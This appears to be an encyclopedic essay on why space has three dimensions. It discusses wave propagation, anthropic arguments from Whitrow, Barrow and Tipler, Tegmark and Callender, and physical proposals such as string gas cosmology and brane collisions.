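Ehrenfest also noted, citing the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard among others, that waves spread differently depending on the number of dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a brief flash spreads as a thin shell and leaves no disturbance behind it. On a stretched membrane, which is two-dimensional, a brief disturbance spreads as a ring, and a weaker disturbance remains everywhere inside it. Waves leave a disturbance behind them in all spaces with an even number of dimensions, but not in those with an odd number from three upwards.

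To see where the tail comes from at n = 2, imagine an infinitely long straight lamp in our own space that flashes once along its whole length. Light from the nearest part of the lamp arrives first, and light from ever more distant parts keeps arriving afterwards. Nothing changes along the direction of the lamp, so the wave behaves exactly like one that spreads from a point in a plane. At distance r from the source, its strength after time t is proportional to

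1/√(c²t² − r²)

where c is the speed of the wave. Before t = r/c, nothing arrives.

In odd dimensions above three, the signal ends sharply but its shape changes. At n = 5, if q(t) is the strength of the source, the wave is proportional to

q/r³ + q′/(c r²)

where q′ is the rate at which q changes, and both are taken at the moment when the wave left. Far away the second term dominates, so a receiver detects how fast the source was changing instead of how strong it was. At n = 7 the rate of change of q′ dominates. Ehrenfest pointed out that a moving electron with a sharp edge would therefore give off fields with violent spikes.

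Only n = 3 gives signals that are both sharp and undistorted. Barrow and Tipler report that the lingering tails led many to suppose that life could exist only in a space with an odd number of dimensions, because organisms need accurate signals. They add that if life also needs undistorted signals, only n = 3 is left. This argument alone would then exclude every other number of dimensions, including two.

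The premise is doubtful because a sender can suppress most of the tail by following each pulse with an equal and opposite one. Far from the source at n = 2, the tail of a single pulse is still at 16% of the pulse's peak strength ten pulse lengths after the signal first arrives, and at 5% after a hundred. An opposite pulse immediately behind it reduces these figures to 0.9% and 0.025%.

Distortion is not a major obstacle either. A receiver that detects how fast a signal changes can add up the changes to recover the signal. Radio receivers in our space already work with altered signals. The field of a short antenna has three terms, like the wave at n = 7, and only the term with the second derivative is noticeable at a distance.

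Nerve impulses do not follow this wave equation. Each stretch of a nerve fibre renews the impulse with its own supply of charged atoms and then returns to rest, so no tail builds up behind it. A fibre in a two-dimensional animal could do the same. Water striders court mates and defend territories with ripples on a pond, which is some evidence that animals could also signal to each other in two dimensions. Barrow and Tipler, however, cite waves on a liquid surface as an example of waves that cannot carry sharply defined signals.

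## Does the need for observers explain why space has three dimensions?

If planetary orbits and atoms are unstable in four or more dimensions, no observer made of atoms could exist there. An anthropic explanation accounts for something we observe by the fact that only some conditions allow observers. Whitrow explained the three dimensions of space this way in 1955, 38 years after Ehrenfest's paper.

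### From orbits to observers

Paley had already connected orbits with life, but he took the inverse-square law as evidence that God had planned for us. Whitrow used similar physics without appealing to God. *A note on space dimensionality constraints relied on Anthropic arguments* (Caruso, 2008) recounts his reasoning that life could evolve on Earth only if the sunlight at its surface never fluctuated greatly. That requires a lasting orbit, which excludes four or more dimensions, and he excluded two with his argument about nerves. He concluded that the number of dimensions might be "partly contingent and partly necessary", meaning that it could have been different but had to be three given that human beings evolved.

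Whitrow's conclusion concerns a single world. In 1971, Gurevich and Mostepanenko imagined a universe containing "metagalaxies" with every number of dimensions. Such a collection of actual worlds or regions is called an ensemble. They inferred that atoms, and therefore life, exist only in metagalaxies with three dimensions, but their result about atoms does not exclude two.

The conditions for human life also differ from the conditions for observers in general, and Caruso's own argument overlooks this difference. Stanley Miller and Harold Urey obtained amino acids by sending electric sparks through methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water. A methane molecule is a tetrahedron, which does not fit in a plane, so Caruso suggests that space already had at least three dimensions when life began. That is a reasonable condition for our kind of life, but a two-dimensional world would have a different chemistry,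 and we cannot infer from the shape of methane whether that chemistry could produce life.

### Barrow and Tipler's caveats

Barrow and Tipler gave the argument its best-known treatment in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. It is in section 4.8 (pages 258 to 276), the last section of their chapter on the rediscovery of the anthropic principle. Other chapters cover design arguments, the constants of nature, the chemistry of water and carbon, extraterrestrial intelligence and the far future. The number of dimensions is a leading example in the book, but the book does not depend on it.

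Whitrow's paper interested Barrow and Tipler partly for historical reasons, because it predates the applications that made anthropic reasoning known. Starting in 1957, the physicist Robert Dicke argued that observers can exist only during a certain stage of cosmic history, which explained some numerical coincidences in cosmology. Brandon Carter named the anthropic principle in the 1970s.

Barrow and Tipler warned that arguments like Whitrow's "rely on the knowledge of our ignorance being complete". They probably meant that we would have to know we haven't overlooked anything, such as a stable structure that is not made of atoms, and nobody knows that.

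They also worried that three dimensions might look special only because physicists worked out their laws in three. Inhabitants of a seven-dimensional world might have written laws that made seven look special. Barrow and Tipler therefore looked for peculiarities in pure mathematics, where this bias should matter less. One was Poincaré's conjecture, a criterion for recognising spheres, which in 1986 remained unproved only for three dimensions. Grigori Perelman has since proved that case, so three is no longer an exception. Their other main example still holds. Flat four-dimensional space allows infinitely many incompatible versions of calculus, whereas flat space of any other dimension allows just one. This might single out a spacetime with three dimensions of space and one of time, but Barrow and Tipler gave no reason why observers should need it.

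Barrow and Tipler wrote that if space has extra dimensions that are curled up, the question becomes why three dimensions are about 10⁶⁰ times larger than the Planck length. That length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which quantum effects on gravity become strong, and it would be a natural size for any dimension. The extra dimensions must also have stayed almost the same size while the other three grew, because the strength of electric forces would vary as 1/R², where R is the size of the extra dimensions. A 1% increase in R would weaken electric forces by about 2%.

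### Tegmark's ensemble and the dimensions of time

String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, needs more dimensions than we see. Some versions have many long-lived states with different numbers of large dimensions. Tegmark argued in 1997 that this variety is a strength of the theory, although it looks like a failure to predict anything. If worlds of all these kinds exist, we should expect to find ourselves in one that can contain observers. He compared this to surveys of galaxies, in which bright galaxies are overrepresented because they are easier to see.

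Tegmark proposed that observers need stability, complexity and predictability. Spaces with more than three dimensions lack stability, because stable orbits and atoms are impossible there. For spaces with fewer than three, he mentioned the problems with nerves and gravity, then conjectured that such worlds are too barren for observers. He argued that predictability requires exactly one dimension of time.

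To make a prediction, an observer measures nearby conditions and calculates what will happen next. Mathematicians call such a problem well posed if the data determine a single solution and small errors in the data cause only limited errors in the result. In our world, a wave u that travels along a line at speed c obeys

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

Suppose the observer's measurement of u is wrong by a small ripple, ε sin(kx). The error at a later time t is ε sin(kx) cos(kct), which never exceeds ε. Without a time dimension, the corresponding equation has a minus sign:

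∂²u/∂y² = −∂²u/∂x²

Here the observer measures u along the line y = 0 and tries to work out its value elsewhere. The same ripple becomes ε sin(kx) cosh(ky), which grows exponentially with distance from that line. A ripple with a wavelength of one millimetre grows about 10²⁷-fold within a centimetre. Shorter ripples grow even faster, so no measurement can be accurate enough.

Two time dimensions cause the same problem. To predict events along one of them, an observer needs data spread over space and the other time dimension. In units where c is 1, an error in that data with wavenumber k across space and q along the other time dimension grows as cosh(√(q² − k²) t) when q > k. Again, there is no limit to how fast it can grow. With one dimension of space and three of time, the equations are the same as ours with space and time exchanged, but the observer would need data from regions from which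 no signal could have reached them.

With extra time dimensions, a proton could also decay into a heavier neutron, a positron and a neutrino. Tegmark did not think this excluded observers, since low-energy particles would remain stable, so his case against extra time dimensions depends on predictability. But Walter Craig and Steven Weinstein showed in 2009 that the problem with several time dimensions becomes well posed if the initial data satisfy a suitable constraint, which removes the growing ripples. The constraint connects distant parts of the data, though, and it is unclear whether an observer who can measure only nearby values could use it.

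Tegmark argued that it is far from obvious that observers could exist in spaces with other numbers of dimensions, though he said explicitly that he had not proved it impossible. Anyone who criticises a theory for allowing such spaces therefore first has to show that observers could live in them. This is a fair defence of ensemble theories against that criticism, but it isn't evidence that an ensemble exists.

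### When the number of worlds matters

Let P(n) be the share of worlds that have n dimensions, and N(n) the average number of observers in such a world. If we reason as though we were a random sample of all observers, the chance of finding ourselves in three dimensions is

P(3)N(3) / [P(1)N(1) + P(2)N(2) + P(3)N(3) + …]

If N(n) is zero except at n = 3, every term in the denominator except P(3)N(3) is zero, and the chance is 100%. This is true however rare three-dimensional worlds are, as long as there are some. For this reason, Tegmark suggested that the prior probabilities may be "completely irrelevant".

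That holds only if worlds without three dimensions contain no observers at all. Suppose instead that four-dimensional worlds contain a few, and ignore all worlds except those with three or four dimensions.

| Observers per world at n = 4, relative to n = 3 | Number of worlds at n = 4, relative to n = 3 | Share of observers at n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | any | 100% |
| one millionth | equal | 99.9999% |
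| one millionth | a million times as many | 50% |
| one millionth | a billion times as many | 0.1% |

In the last row, there are a thousand observers in four dimensions for every one in three. Showing that observers are rare at n = 4 is therefore not enough without some idea of how common such worlds are. Tegmark's argument does not rule out rare observers, because he claims only that there are plausibly none.

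In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark proposed a more ambitious theory, that every consistent mathematical structure exists physically. These structures include spaces with any number of dimensions, so three-dimensional ones make up a vanishingly small share. He accepted that our observation of three dimensions would refute the theory if observers could exist in spaces with other numbers of dimensions.

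Counting observers is harder still if the ensemble is infinite. In some models of inflation, the early period of very rapid expansion, new regions of space keep forming forever. The number of observers is then infinite for every habitable n, and physicists have to choose a rule, called a measure, for comparing these infinities. *Measures for a Multidimensional Multiverse* (2012) applied two such rules to regions with different numbers of large dimensions. Under one rule, observers in three or more dimensions should typically live at about the time when the cosmological constant begins to dominate the expansion. We do live at about that time, but so would observers in four dimensions, so this success doesn't help explain why n is 3.

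In *Populating the Landscape*, Hawking and Hertog rejected this kind of explanation. They argued that we already know three dimensions are large, so a theory only has to give this outcome a nonzero probability. In their view, we should then take n = 3 as given and use the theory to predict other things, such as the pattern of fluctuations in the cosmic background radiation. They reasoned that a single observation cannot tell us whether three dimensions were likely or lucky.

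This conclusion is too hasty, because one observation can favour one theory over another even though it cannot measure a probability. If one theory says that all observers see three dimensions and another says that 0.1% do, our observation raises the odds of the first theory over the second about a thousandfold. This calculation assumes that we may treat ourselves as a random sample of observers. Hawking and Hertog's approach does not assume this, so the billion-to-one example is a problem only for people who make that assumption.

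### Are there three dimensions, or must there be?

Callender objects that even if life requires three dimensions, our existence shows only that space has three, not that it must. He separates the question of how many dimensions space has from why it has that many. Our existence, like that of stable orbits, is evidence about the number, but it would explain the number only if we also assumed that observers had to exist. Callender considers that assumption vaguely theological.

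He makes the point with a parody. Two linked iron rings are hard to separate without breaking them. In four dimensions it would be easy, because one ring could slip past the other through the extra dimension. We could therefore "derive" three dimensions from the difficulty of separating rings, but nobody would say that this difficulty is why space has three dimensions. The difficulty is a result of space having three dimensions, and stable orbits seem to be one too.

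The objection works against Whitrow's argument if there is only one world, but a real ensemble of worlds changes the question. No law of nature requires the Earth to be at a distance from the Sun where water stays liquid. Its position is unsurprising, though, because there are many planets at many distances, and observers who need liquid water live on the suitable ones. If there are also many regions with different numbers of dimensions, the same reasoning explains why we see three. It does not explain why our region has three dimensions, just as the facts about water do not explain how the Earth came to be where it is. We would still need a physical account of that history, but our good luck would need no further explanation.

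Callender partly accepts this reply. He calls theories that use an ensemble to explain the speed of light wildly speculative, but thinks they improve on existing explanations of three dimensions in that they state openly what varies and under what constraints. Hawking and Hertog agree that anthropic reasoning is meaningless without a theory of which features can vary and how. Such a theory also has to specify the laws in each kind of world, which is difficult. *The problem of what exists* considers ensembles in which n need not be a whole number, and concedes that we have little idea what the laws would be in, say, 3.657898 dimensions.

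Philosophers and physicists still disagree about whether anthropic reasoning belongs here. Caruso considers it almost unavoidable, because we must consult experience to find the number of dimensions. But experience answers only Callender's question of how many dimensions there are, and counting them requires no assumption about observers. De Bianchi (2015), in *Explanation and the dimensionality of space*, rejects anthropic explanations and prefers to follow Kant in connecting the number of dimensions with the inverse-square law. Silver recently left open whether geometry itself favours our number of dimensions, we observe it because of a selection effect, or physicists have found reasons after the fact for an arbitrary number. He adds that the arguments all use theories developed in a world like ours.

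### Physical processes that could favour three

A physical process might have made exactly three dimensions grow, whether or not anyone observed them. The best-known proposal is string gas cosmology, which Robert Brandenberger and Cumrun Vafa introduced in 1989. They supposed that the universe began small and hot, with all nine of string theory's space dimensions curled up and some strings wrapped around them like rubber bands. Stretching a wrapped string takes energy, so a dimension could grow only if the strings around it met others wrapped in the opposite direction and annihilated.

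Whether two strings meet depends on the number of spatial dimensions, n. A moving string traces out a two-dimensional surface in spacetime. Two such surfaces generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of spacetime, so 2 + 2 must be at least n + 1, and n can be at most 3. If two dimensions have grown, strings wound around a third can still meet, and it can grow as well. Once three are large, strings wound around a fourth almost always miss each other.

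This argument is elegant, but the strings may not behave as it requires. *Modified Gravity and Cosmology* (2011), a review, reports calculations in which either all the strings annihilate and every dimension grows, or the strings stop meeting and every dimension stays small. Brandenberger and Pasiecznik (2024), in *On the Origin of the SO(9) → SO(3) × SO(6) Symmetry Breaking*, acknowledge that the scenario also needs a long, nearly static hot phase, which Einstein's equations do not allow, so its inventors assumed that phase without deriving it. *Cosmological Dynamics of the Thermal Scalar Near the Hagedorn Temperature* (2026) keeps the argument for three dimensions and tries to improve the equations for the hot phase.

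Matrix models might provide the missing dynamics. The IKKT model, a proposed exact formulation of one version of string theory, starts with ten large matrices instead of a space. One matrix gives rise to time and the other nine to the dimensions of space. The equations treat those nine alike, but in some computer simulations three grow and six stay small. Brandenberger and Pasiecznik suggest that wrapped strings are again the cause. They calculated that, to a first approximation, parallel strings in this model exert no force on each other, so the strings could annihilate only by colliding. But they noted in 2024 that the simulation results still depended on the numerical method.

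Ruth Durrer, Martin Kunz and Mairi Sakellariadou applied the same kind of count to branes in 2005. Branes are objects in string theory with various numbers of dimensions, and our world might be one of them. A brane with p dimensions of space traces out p + 1 dimensions in a ten-dimensional spacetime. Two such branes generally meet if 2(p + 1) is at least 10, so branes with four or more dimensions collide and decay, while those with three or fewer mostly survive. This explains why we don't live on a four-dimensional brane, but two-dimensional branes survive too. We might still have to appeal to the needs of observers to explain why we don't live on one of those.

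String gas cosmology has one clear advantage over the anthropic explanation, because it makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. It predicts that gravitational waves from the early universe are slightly stronger at short wavelengths, whereas the standard models of inflation predict the opposite. But measuring these waves would test the scenario as a whole, not specifically its explanation of why space has three dimensions.

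If one of these processes produces three large dimensions everywhere, there are no regions with other numbers of dimensions for the anthropic explanation to rule out. In a similar case, described in a New York Review of Books review of Barrow and Tipler's book, Stephen Hawking and Barry Collins used the need for observers to explain why the universe looks the same in all directions. Inflation later offered a physical mechanism, and the physicist Heinz Pagels concluded that the anthropic principle had become irrelevant to that question.

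Tegmark thought it would be an embarrassing coincidence if a physical mechanism selected the one number of dimensions that suits observers. But with nine dimensions available, the number of large ones can only be between zero and nine. If each outcome were equally likely, the chance of getting three would be one in ten, which hardly requires an ensemble of worlds to explain.
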